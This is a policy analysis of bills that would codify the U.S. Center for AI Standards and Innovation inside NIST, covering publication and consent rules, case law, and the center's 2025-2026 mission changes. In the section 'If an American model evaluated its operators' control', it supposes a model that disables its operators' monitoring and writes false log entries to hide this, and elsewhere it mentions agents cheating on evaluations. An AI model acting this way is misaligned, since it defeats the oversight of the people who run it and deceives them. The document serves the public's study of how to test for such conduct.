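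Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, has modest expectations of the House bill. He told Transformer that if it passed, the center could do "something similar to what they're really doing", perhaps a little better and a little more of it. He would like the United States to be able to do what the British AI Security Institute does. His assessment implies that codifying the center would change little without more capacity, though he did not say that its legal home is unimportant.

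The British institute is useful to this argument because it also has no direct regulatory powers. According to Transformer, it still contributes to regulation and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. Money, staff and access to senior officials could explain that difference better than a statute. Transformer cautions that the British model may not work in Washington, where the government is organized differently.

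Recent changes in who directs the center also suggest that its legal home has limited importance, because the shift toward the White House that Reuters and ABC News reported did not require a change in the law. The two former officials who described the new reporting line to the Associated Press did not say where the center should be housed.

People who think the center's direction is decisive still disagree about which direction is best. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Her organization had asked for a statute two years earlier. That request is compatible with her hope, but a law that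 only establishes the center would not guarantee that such experts lead it.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require the center to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the proposal, the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It would have little effect if the center could not finish its evaluations in time.

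IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to carry out everything the administration has assigned to it, or $26 million to run only basic evaluations and write baseline standards. Both figures are well above the center's present funding.

Khan identifies another weakness that moving the center out of NIST might not fix. OpenAI's proposal would have the center develop its test methods with the companies whose models it tests, because the government lacks the model access, methods and talent to do the work alone. Khan regards this lack as a choice, since the government could acquire all three. Until it does, the center would depend on the industry for much of its knowledge, whether it was in NIST or the Department of Energy.

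The law still matters because Congress decides how much authority an office has and can influence who leads it. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, shows that a statute can create a powerful position and give the person who holds it almost no protection. The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of overseeing frontier developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Secretary would choose this person without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and calls the result "an at-will appointee with no budget".

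### The questions on which they disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact and prediction.

1. Would NIST's statutory purposes govern the center? People who fear entrenchment assume that the competitiveness language in NIST's founding law would influence what the center tests and publishes. If the language has little practical effect, their case has to rest on the Commerce Department's leadership, the wording of the new bills and the influence of industry.

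2. What has moved the center's mission so far? If the pressure came from NIST or from the Commerce Department's growth mission, a different home might relieve it. If it came from the White House, it could follow the center to any executive department, and the more useful protection would be specific legal duties that officials could not easily ignore.

3. How has NIST handled duties to protect safety and security? Brookings sees a good precedent in its facial recognition tests, whereas Oduro saw it neglect the public's concerns while it was planning the Safety Institute. NIST's record on earlier assignments could show whether it publishes unwelcome findings and whether it keeps working on a danger when industry would prefer that it stopped.

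4. Does the center need power to compel? The Federation of American Scientists regards NIST's lack of regulatory authority as part of its appeal. But a developer that volunteers for a test can also refuse the next one. Congress would have to weigh the information that a legal power could secure against the cooperation it might cost.

5. Would another home do better? According to Transformer, the Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while State and War have expertise in diplomacy and military uses of AI. Each of these departments has priorities of its own, and any of them could come into conflict with a safety finding.

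## What the bills in Congress would write into law

Two bills in the current Congress would write the center into law inside NIST, and Congress has passed neither. The Senate bill, S. 3952, is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Young and Cantwell reintroduced in February 2026. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as still in committee and its last action as a corrected reprint on March 19. The House bill, H.R. 9363, is Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shows that it was introduced on June 18 and that the House Science Committee approved it on June 25, and records no later action.

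This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers in the same form by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Similar bills have lapsed before. In 2024 the four senators now behind S. 3952 introduced S. 4178, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. MeriTalk reported that a version of it cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote. Obernolte's H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have set up a center with a matching name at NIST, and the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024. Both bills lapsed the following January without a floor vote. The current bills reuse much of their text, and H.R. 9363 still has a section headed "artificial intelligence advancement and reliability". A bill in 2027 would probably reuse text from the current bills, so their wording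 matters even if they lapse.

### A guidance office or a testing office

S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would create a center that mainly writes guidance. Its one mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment" of AI systems. The bill also lists 17 functions. The center would support red-teaming (structured attempts to make a system fail), catalog existing tests, develop ways to label AI-generated images and text, write a toolkit for recovering from cyberattacks, and keep a list of occupations that need more training. It would also examine safeguards against the "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The center could assess AI systems using public information or whatever companies volunteered, but the bill does not set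 up a process for testing models before release, the center's best-known work.

This is close to what the White House asked for. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios told a House hearing in January that the center should concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards.

H.R. 9363 is closer to the office that now exists. The committee adopted a complete replacement for the introduced text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), and then added three smaller amendments. The result would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST within 60 days. The center would have three activities:

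- measuring risks from AI systems, "including national security risks and economic security risks";
- supporting the exchange of information between federal agencies and outside organizations, so that someone can reduce those risks;
- supporting activities to ensure continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation.

The center's director "shall" carry out a longer list of duties. The most detailed is to evaluate and improve security measures and to "seek to reduce any risk of misuse". It covers seven threats, all of which involve an outsider attacking a system. They include tampering with a model, data leaks, jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read.

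The director must also set up a process for developers outside adversary countries to enter voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests. These tests would cover risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The director must evaluate advanced systems from both the United States and foreign adversaries. Evaluating American systems would go beyond present practice, since all the models the center is known to have assessed on its own in 2026 are Chinese. But Congress would not set a minimum number of American models, and a developer could still refuse to hand over an unreleased one.

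The remaining duties include helping NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, finding out whether companies adopt them, and comparing American systems with those of adversaries. A final clause lets the director take any other action needed for the three activities.

H.R. 9363 would also require the White House to include the center's director whenever it convened agencies on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The Secretary would choose a director with suitable experience, but the director would have no fixed term and the Secretary could replace them at any time.

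Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 on the technical experts the center could hire outside the normal civil service rules. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) puts the comparable limit in the Senate bill at 30.

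The whole House section would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed it at the end of 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. Obernolte told the January hearing that the government needed something with a "long-term mission" instead of a new agency under every administration, but five years is only a little longer than one presidential term. After the section expired, the center could stay open, but it would exist only at the Secretary's discretion, as it does now. S. 3952 sets no expiry date for the center.

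Under the House bill, the Secretary of Commerce "may" study moving the center but does not have to. The study would consider transferring the center to another agency of the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. Either option would keep the center under the same Secretary. If the Secretary conducted the study, he or she would have 30 days to send it to the two congressional committees that oversee NIST.

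### Publication and consent

Under H.R. 9363 the director "may" publish any evaluation, "as the Director determines appropriate", so a director who published nothing would comply. The introduced version also left the publication of evaluations to the director's discretion, but it required the center to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. The committee's substitute dropped that requirement, though NIST would presumably go on publishing guidance, since unpublished guidance is of little use.

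The substitute added an integrity clause saying that anything the center publishes should go through the internal review that NIST's laboratories use for their papers, as far as the director finds this practicable. Scientific review could make it harder for an official to quietly rewrite a finding. It would not stop officials from withholding one, because reviewers see only the papers that are submitted for publication.

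Three further provisions would protect companies. Information that a developer gives the center to carry out its duties would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could not make it public without the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate a related activity of that developer. This last rule resembles one that Congress attached in 2014 to NIST's work on cyber risks to infrastructure. Both rules make companies more likely to be candid but make the information less useful to regulators. The new rule could keep a regulator from acting on the government's best evidence of a danger.

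Another clause states that the section gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The center has none now, so the clause changes nothing in practice, but it rules out the argument that a broadly worded duty implies a power to compel.

S. 3952 is stricter about secrecy. The company would decide what counted as confidential, and only the company and the center could then have access to it. The director of NIST could release combined data from several companies if it did not identify them. Read literally, the bill would prevent the center from showing a company's confidential material to the intelligence agencies, which makes little sense for an office that is supposed to look for weapons risks. The drafters were probably thinking of companies contributing to standards, where the main worry is a competitor obtaining a trade secret.

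### Leadership in, safety out

In the introduced version of H.R. 9363, the third activity was to "ensure continued leadership" in AI. The substitute changed this to "support activities to ensure continued leadership". A laboratory of this size cannot ensure that the United States leads the world in AI, and the amended wording requires only that it contribute. The activity is still mandatory. Neither version defines leadership, so a Secretary could take it to mean having the most capable models, selling the most abroad, or being the best at testing.

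In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, chairman Brian Babin called the package of bills an "important step toward securing America's leadership in artificial intelligence".

But this language predates the center's renaming. The official title of H.R. 9497, from 2024, already referred to "continued United States leadership" in research, development and evaluation of "the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The title of H.R. 9363, from 2026, still refers to leadership and AI systems but drops "the robustness, resilience, and safety", so the stated goal is now leadership in AI rather than in making AI safe and robust.

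Neither the committee's substitute for H.R. 9363 nor the section of S. 3952 that would establish the center uses the word "safety." Both bills often use "security" and "reliability." Much safety work, such as testing for biological weapons, fits under those words, so the omission is partly a difference in wording. Loss of human control is harder to fit under them, and neither bill mentions it.

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat on the committee and a cosponsor of the bill, proposed wording that would have come close. Her amendment, published as the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of threats. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. She withdrew the amendment, but that isn't good evidence that her colleagues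 objected to those words. The amendment also dealt with child safety, and the House Science Committee's record of what happened to each proposal, *Full Committee Markup*, describes it only as adding child safety assessments.

The House Science Committee did adopt two amendments that partly address the risk of losing control of AI. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" to the risks that voluntary tests may cover, though only "as considered practicable and appropriate". Researchers fear that people could lose control of AI, and one of the main ways this could happen is through AI systems that improve AI systems with little human involvement. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added a provision for the center to support NIST's laboratories in work on standards for testing agents. His wording covers systems that take "self-directed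 actions in service of a goal specified by the user". An agent that works toward some other goal is more worrying, but testing under this clause could still reveal one, since testers would have to run the agent to see what it did.

The third adopted amendment, from Foushee, concerns explainability and interpretability, the study of why a model produces the output it does. According to the House Science Committee, it would add testing to advance both to the same standards work. Such research could help testers tell whether a model behaves well only because it is being observed. All three amendments passed by voice vote, so the committee seems to have been willing to move toward addressing loss of control as long as the wording stayed technical.

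### Which law the center would belong to

S. 3952 would add the center to the NIST Act as a new section 22B, directly after the section on AI. H.R. 9363 would add it to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 instead. The difference matters to anyone who fears that NIST's founding purposes would govern the center.

Section 272 ties the Secretary's general power to "the purposes of this chapter", meaning chapter 7, which contains the NIST Act. The House version would establish the center under the National AI Initiative Act, which is in chapter 119, and the center would get its activities and duties from its own section there. On the plain wording, then, the old purposes in chapter 7 would not govern the House version of the center, though they would formally apply to the Senate version.

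The separation is incomplete because the House bill would still put the center "in" NIST, under a director whose laboratory plan and visiting committee already lean toward industry. To do anything its own section did not cover, the center would have to rely on NIST's general powers, which are tied to the agency's purposes.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also sets out purposes for the government-wide initiative it directed the president to establish. The first is to "ensure continued United States leadership in artificial intelligence research and development", a phrase H.R. 9363's drafters evidently worked from. The second is to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI. These purposes don't apply to everything in the law, but a lawyer looking for a competitiveness purpose near the new section would find one without opening the NIST Act.

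The House bill refers to one section of the NIST Act, section 278h-1, where Congress put NIST's duties on trustworthiness, including safety. The director would have to avoid "unnecessary duplication" of NIST's existing AI work under that section. This requirement is routine and sensible, but it would also give a director who disliked some kind of safety research a respectable reason to leave it to NIST's other laboratories.

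### What courts do with purposes and broad duties

Even where a purpose clause applies, it cannot cancel the provisions that follow it. In *Sturgeon v. Frost* (2019), the National Park Service had stopped an Alaskan hunter, John Sturgeon, from taking his hovercraft up a river through a national preserve. The Service argued, among other things, that the law creating the preserve aimed to protect rivers. The Supreme Court ruled for Sturgeon because the law's operative text exempted land and water that the federal government did not own from the Service's ordinary rules, and general statements of purpose could not override that exemption.

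This means that no one could use the Senate bill's competitiveness purpose to strike out the center's function of examining safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. But the purpose would matter where the text left a choice open, and both bills leave a great many choices to the director. An official choosing which of two models to test, for example, could reasonably look to the purposes for guidance.

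Under a related rule, a specific provision controls over a general one when the two overlap. In *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012), the owners of a bankrupt airport hotel wanted to auction it without letting their bank bid with the debt it was owed. Bankruptcy law had a specific clause on such sales, which protected the bank's right to bid, and a general clause that seemed to allow other arrangements. The Court held that the specific clause controlled, because otherwise the owners could use the general clause to do what the specific one prohibited.

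The rule that specific provisions prevail over general ones helps a safety mission only to the extent that the specific provisions support it. A firm duty to test American models for biological risks would prevail over a general aim of helping industry. But the consent rule in H.R. 9363 is also specific, so it would prevail over NIST's general permission to publish data that matter to the public.

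Someone also has to be able to enforce a duty. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required the Bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection. The Supreme Court agreed that this duty was mandatory but rejected the claim, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, lets courts compel only discrete actions that the law requires. Courts cannot supervise how well an agency pursues a broad goal.

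Most of H.R. 9363's requirements are closer to broad goals than to discrete actions. The duties to "measure risks," "seek to reduce any risk of misuse" and support American leadership leave almost everything to the director. A trade association therefore could not go to court to make the center more helpful to industry, nor could a safety group do so to make it more careful. The duty to evaluate American systems is a little firmer. A court might object if the center tested none, but it would be unlikely to tell the director which models to test or how thoroughly.

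Some duties in the bill are discrete. The director must publish a definition of the systems the bill covers within 180 days, and the Secretary must report to Congress every year. To sue over a missed deadline, a plaintiff would still have to show that it caused a concrete injury, which is not easy. Congress would be more likely to enforce these duties, through hearings and the budget.

The leadership language could have the most effect through the annual report. The report must describe the goals, priorities and metrics that guide the center's three activities, so officials would need a metric for the center's contribution to American leadership as well as for its work on measuring risk. The report must also assess the state of international competition and any new capabilities that could affect national or economic security. People tend to work toward what they have to report, and it is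 easier to count the American standards that other countries have adopted than the catastrophes that did not happen.

### If an American model evaded its operators' control

Suppose that H.R. 9363 has become law as the committee approved it. An American developer lets the center test an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. In the test, the model disables its operators' monitoring software and writes false log entries that hide the change. The testers reproduce the result several times. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks.

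The center would almost certainly have been allowed to run this test. Agreements cover risks to national or economic security, and a model that can escape monitoring is plainly a risk to a power company or an army that uses it. The risks listed in the bill are only examples. But nothing in the bill would have required the center to look for this behavior. The duty on misuse would not have applied, because nobody misused the model. A director could have complied fully by testing only for cyber and weapons risks, which would not have revealed the problem.

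Once the center has the finding, its obligations are light. It has a general duty to consult the White House science office, the intelligence agencies and the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, but no deadline for passing on an urgent result. It must also support the exchange of information that helps others reduce risks, which suggests telling the developer and the agencies, again with no deadline. The annual report is due within 90 days of the president's budget, normally in the spring. If the test took place in June, the report might reach Congress 11 months later, and it need not identify the model. NIST's director would also have to keep the two oversight committees informed under section 278i, an existing duty that comes from the NIST Act and is probably the strongest obligation in this example.

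The center's director could choose to do much more. The director could take the result directly to the National Security Council and recommend a delay, and could also publish an evaluation. The director could share the result with the British institute too, since the bill permits exchanges with similar bodies in countries that are not adversaries.

How much the director could publish depends on what counts as information that the developer "shared with or provided to" the center. The model and the company's internal documents clearly count. It is less clear whether the center's own observations do. A narrow reading would treat them as the center's, because its staff produced them, but a broad reading would require the developer's consent to publish them, because they derive from access the developer gave.

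The narrow reading seems better. The bill covers evaluations in one clause and information from companies in another, and permission to publish evaluations would mean little for unreleased American models if their developers could always veto publication. But a company's lawyer would certainly advise asking for consent, and a cautious government lawyer might well do the same. The agreement between the center and the company could also require consent.

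If the broad reading prevailed, the center would be freer to publish about Chinese models than about American ones. Developers such as DeepSeek release models that anyone can download, so the center can test them without asking, but it would need consent to test an unreleased American model. The difference would result from how the center obtained access, even if nobody suppressed a finding.

The bill would also bar the center from ordering the developer to delay or repair the model. Federal and state regulators could not use the developer's information to restrict the model, even if they otherwise had the power to do so. The uncertainty about the center's observations applies here too, so a regulator could safely rely only on evidence from another source, and before release there may not be one. After release, the center could repeat the test on the public version and the developer would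 have no claim on the results, but other people would already be using the model.

S. 3952 would further strengthen the developer's position by letting it declare what it had provided confidential, after which only the company and the center could have access to it. The director could release information derived from this material only after combining it with other information and removing identifying detail, which is hard to do with a result about a single model. The access rule might also conflict with the duty to inform Congress. Under the reasoning in *RadLAX*, a company could argue that the specific limit prevails, although courts might hesitate to read a law as keeping information from Congress unless its text is explicit.

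### Old purposes or new text

If either bill entrenched a focus on competitiveness, it would do so mainly through its own provisions. NIST's founding purposes would not formally govern the center under H.R. 9363. Under S. 3952 they would, but they could not override the functions Congress assigned to the center, and no court would enforce them as duties. They would influence the center indirectly, through NIST's plans, its reviewers and the habits of an agency that sees industry as its customer, as they already do without a statute.

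The leadership activity in H.R. 9363 is the most visible part of the new text, but it matters less than its prominence suggests. It is as vague as the duty to measure risks, has no priority over that duty, and would expire on the same day. It would affect the body's work through the yearly metrics and by giving officials a lawful reason to spend scarce staff time on promotion.

The provisions on information would have more effect, because they are specific enough to decide particular cases. They would let a developer withhold its information from the public and keep regulators from using it. They aren't intended to promote competitiveness, and sponsors who cared only about safety might accept them to get access to models. In the example, though, all of them favor the developer, and a later director who wanted to be tougher could not waive them.

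A later director could more easily make up for what the bills leave out. H.R. 9363 permits tests for loss of control, so a sympathetic director could start them at once, though an unsympathetic one could stop them just as fast. Congress could change that with little drafting. It could restore Foushee's two threats to the list, state that the center's own test results are not the developer's information, and require the director to report a serious finding to the oversight committees within a few days. That deadline would also be the kind of discrete duty that the Utah case requires. Congress could make all of these changes without moving the center out of NIST or rewriting the 1988 purposes.

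## What changed the center's mission between 2023 and 2026

Congress did not change NIST's statutory purposes between 2023 and 2026, but the center's stated mission changed a great deal. The period is therefore a rough test of how much those purposes matter. It can also be used to test H.R. 9363, by asking which later events the version approved by the House Science Committee would have prevented if it had been law from January 2025. The bill should do well, because its drafters had already seen most of those events by June 2026.

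### Three mission statements

The strategic vision NIST announced for the institute in 2024 put safety first. Its two core principles were that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that "AI safety depends on science". The institute also planned to "facilitate safe and responsible AI innovation", so innovation was already part of its mission.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's statement of June 3, 2025 uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick called the renamed center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", which kept the second of the 2024 principles but dropped the first. He still wanted the department to "identify vulnerabilities and threats" in American and foreign systems, and much of that work is safety testing.

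Three of his six tasks broadly continued the institute's work: writing guidelines, testing models under voluntary agreements, and working with other agencies on evaluations. The other three were new and concerned international competition, flaws in adversaries' systems, and foreign regulation.

The 2025 task list dropped most of the cooperation, along with safety as an aim. In 2024 the institute had been planning to host its counterparts from other countries near San Francisco. The 2025 list has no similar task, and the only partners it mentions are companies, private evaluators and federal agencies, not universities or civil society. Some of this contrast comes from comparing a statement of principles with a list of tasks, which would naturally leave out some of the philosophy. But the list does include foreign regulation, so it could have included safety too.

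NIST's current mission page still lists the six tasks, so the center's written mission has changed only once, in June 2025. The events of 2026 affected who directs the center and what it may publish.

Carvao (2025) interprets the 2025 renaming as a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness above everything else. MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the core mission had continued. The stated mission did change as Carvao describes, but Carson's view fits the center's testing better.

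### The change of president and the new name

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the order directed the agency to write guidelines and reports on generative AI, secure software, synthetic content and global engagement in standards, and to ensure that testing environments were available. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and ordered a review of agency actions under Biden's order that might hinder this goal.

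Revoking Biden's order did not close the institute, because the Department of Commerce had set it up separately, at Biden's direction, within days of the order. If H.R. 9363 had been law in early 2025, supporters would have had much less to worry about, since no Secretary could have lawfully closed the center. The rest of Biden's program would still have ended, because the bill is mostly about security testing and does not require the reports he had asked for.

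In its list of mandates, last updated in March 2026, NIST marks Biden's order as rescinded. The 2020 and 2022 laws on trustworthy AI are still in force despite the change of president, but their duties fall on NIST as a whole, so Lutnick could give the center a mission that did not mention them.

If H.R. 9363 had been law, Lutnick could not have chosen the center's name, because the bill sets one. The bill would hardly have affected his task list, since most of the tasks match duties in its text. Opposing foreign regulation is harder to justify under the bill, which tells the center to support American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. Arguing against another country's law is none of these. But Lutnick could have claimed that it supported American leadership in those fields, and it is hard to see who could have sued to stop him.

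### Two directors in four months

According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days into his tenure as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder version, in which the department itself chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded.

The result of the test is the same whichever version is right. H.R. 9363 does not protect the director from dismissal, so it would not have prevented this event. Its requirement of suitable experience would not have blocked Fall's appointment as the replacement either, since Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

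A Commerce spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would help ensure that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models". This is one of the more safety-friendly interpretations of "leadership", which H.R. 9363 does not define. The same department had dropped "safety" from the center's name, so officials have a lot of room to interpret the word as favoring safety or not.

*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fall's own departure was confirmed on July 20. No statute could have kept him from leaving, but a more permanent office might have attracted more candidates to replace him.

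### The June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave other agencies work similar to the center's. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

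The order does not mention the center. The three agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, and several White House officials on the process and the framework. The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, and the order does not list Commerce or NIST among the officials and agencies to be consulted on that decision. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing system.

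Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought the order assigned a new group work the center was already doing. But the order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so it did not give the center's biology and chemistry work to anyone else.

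H.R. 9363 would have slightly limited the order's effect. A president cannot use an executive order to cancel a duty imposed by Congress, and Trump's order does not affect any "authority granted by law" to an agency. If the center had its own statute, it could have cited that clause to defend its evaluations, which now rest on NIST's general powers. The White House would also have had to include the center's director when it convened agencies on AI policy. But the bill does not make the center the government's lead tester, so Trump could still have given that role to the NSA.

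The bill would not have made the results of this process public either. The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August. It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The halt to published evaluations

The Commerce Department had already started to say less about the center's work in May, when it removed a section of its website on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. H.R. 9363 would require a process for making such agreements, but it would not require the Secretary to tell the public who had signed one.

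The larger change came a week after the June order. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. Concern was growing at the time that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

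This explanation deserves some weight, because a detailed report on what a model can do for hackers is useful to them, and an official who cared only about safety might want to keep parts of it secret. The decision is also hard to attribute to concern for American industry, because the best-known commercial argument was for publishing. Senator Budd argued in his office's letter that open findings strengthen America's "competitive ecosystem" of AI researchers and testers, and that the center's public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He asked the White House to let the NSA and the center work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

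On July 17, less than six weeks after the reported directive, the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which publicly described the cyber capabilities of a Chinese open-weight model. Secrecy about dangerous capabilities therefore does not fully explain what the center did after the directive. The center found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, and had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. The center also noted that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

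This was an odd report to let through if officials mainly wanted to avoid informing attackers, since it identifies a freely available model that will help with an attack. Perhaps they thought warning companies off a Chinese product was worth that risk, or perhaps they were approving reports one at a time. Either policy would let unflattering findings about Chinese models reach the public more easily than those about American ones. There is no public evidence that anyone suppressed a finding to protect an American developer, but a selective halt makes it much harder to check whether anyone did.

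Under H.R. 9363, the decision to publish would have belonged to the center's director. Cairncross would have had no formal power over it, so he would have needed Fall's agreement or a Secretary willing to appoint a director who would agree. This might have delayed the halt, and it would have made one official responsible for it. It would not have ensured that reports continued, because the bill does not require the director to publish any.

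NIST's existing duty to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" does not seem to have done much to inform them of the halt. Budd sits on one of them, the Senate Commerce Committee, and his letter cites the Wall Street Journal for the news. NIST may have told committee staff privately, but ABC News reported that Congress was asking in August why the reports had stopped. H.R. 9363 would add an annual report, but in June 2026 the next one would have been most of a year away.

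### The second new name and the White House

On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the center soon had a new name to match. H.R. 9363 would have kept the old name in law, but officials could have used another one in practice, as in 2025, when Trump authorized the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War without changing its legal name.

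The reported plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House matters much more. In October, Reuters relayed a White House official's statement to The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. The Associated Press story about staff reporting informally to the White House followed in November.

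The House Science Committee's substitute text for H.R. 9363 (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce establish the center through the under secretary who runs NIST. A formal White House takeover of the center would have contradicted that text, so the bill might have slowed a complete transfer. But the plan as reported did not go that far. Agencies often lend staff to the White House, and no provision of the bill would stop the center's director from taking informal instructions from a presidential adviser.

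Of the events since January 2025, H.R. 9363 would clearly have prevented only the two renamings, and even those only in law. It would have put formal obstacles in the way of the publication halt and the move toward the White House, but a determined administration could have got around them. It would not have affected the removal of Burns or the deletion of the page about testing agreements, and it would have changed the new task list very little. The bill's main benefit would have been to protect the office from being closed, which did not happen.

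### Executive direction or a statute without an anchor

One explanation for these changes is that the president and his officials wanted them. The NIST Act did not change between 2024, when the institute declared that beneficial AI depended on safety, and 2025, when Lutnick dropped that principle, so the law cannot by itself explain the new mission. Lutnick also said he was acting "under the direction of President Trump" when he announced the mission, and he did not cite NIST's founding law in his statement.

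Trump himself has taken three different approaches to AI while NIST's statutory purposes, including competitiveness, stayed the same. In a February 2019 executive order, he told NIST to plan for standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems, and in December 2020 he signed another on trustworthy AI in government. In 2025 his administration steered the center toward industry and foreign competition. A year later, amid alarm over models like Mythos, it gave security agencies the lead on cyber testing and restricted what the center could publish.

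The rival explanation is that NIST's statute made the shift easy because it did not tie the center to safety. Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress or have to explain why safety was no longer a principle. If Congress had required the center to test for loss of control and publish its findings, he would have had to continue that work, persuade Congress to change the law, or break it. The 1988 purposes may also have made the new mission easier to defend, since they focus so much on American industry.

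These explanations are compatible. Executive direction explains when the mission changed and what it became, and the lack of firm duties explains why it was so easy to change. The evidence that NIST's purposes or the Commerce Department's focus on growth moved the center toward industry is much weaker. In 2026 the pressure came largely from outside the department, and the center's formal superiors lost influence over it. Commerce had a clear institutional interest in keeping its own testers in charge of testing, but it failed to do so.

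NIST had statutory language on trustworthy AI throughout this period, so the center needed a set of duties, rather than a better purpose clause, to keep its mission stable.

One case can only partly settle this. The center was inside NIST throughout, so its history cannot show whether a Secretary of Energy would have treated it any better. It also went through only one change of party in the White House. The technology changed at the same time, and a different president might also have wanted secrecy after seeing what Mythos could do. Several of the most important facts, including the order to stop publishing and the new reporting line, come from unnamed officials whose motives are unknown. The 1988 purposes may also have affected the center in less visible ways, such as which projects NIST's managers thought worth proposing.

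### The work that continued

The center's testing changed much less than its mission statement. Two sources told Transformer in July 2026 that frontier model testing and research had continued in the same way since the Biden administration. Gizmodo reported in June that the center would probably keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety. More companies also had testing agreements, which only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024.

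Some of the center's research goes beyond its official task list. Its research blog has a post on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which affects whether people can trust a model's test results. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 helps explain why such work was possible. NIST's summary of the plan includes investment in AI "interpretability, control, and robustness", as well as biosecurity and the evaluation of national security risks in frontier models. An official who wanted to study loss of control could find support in the plan.

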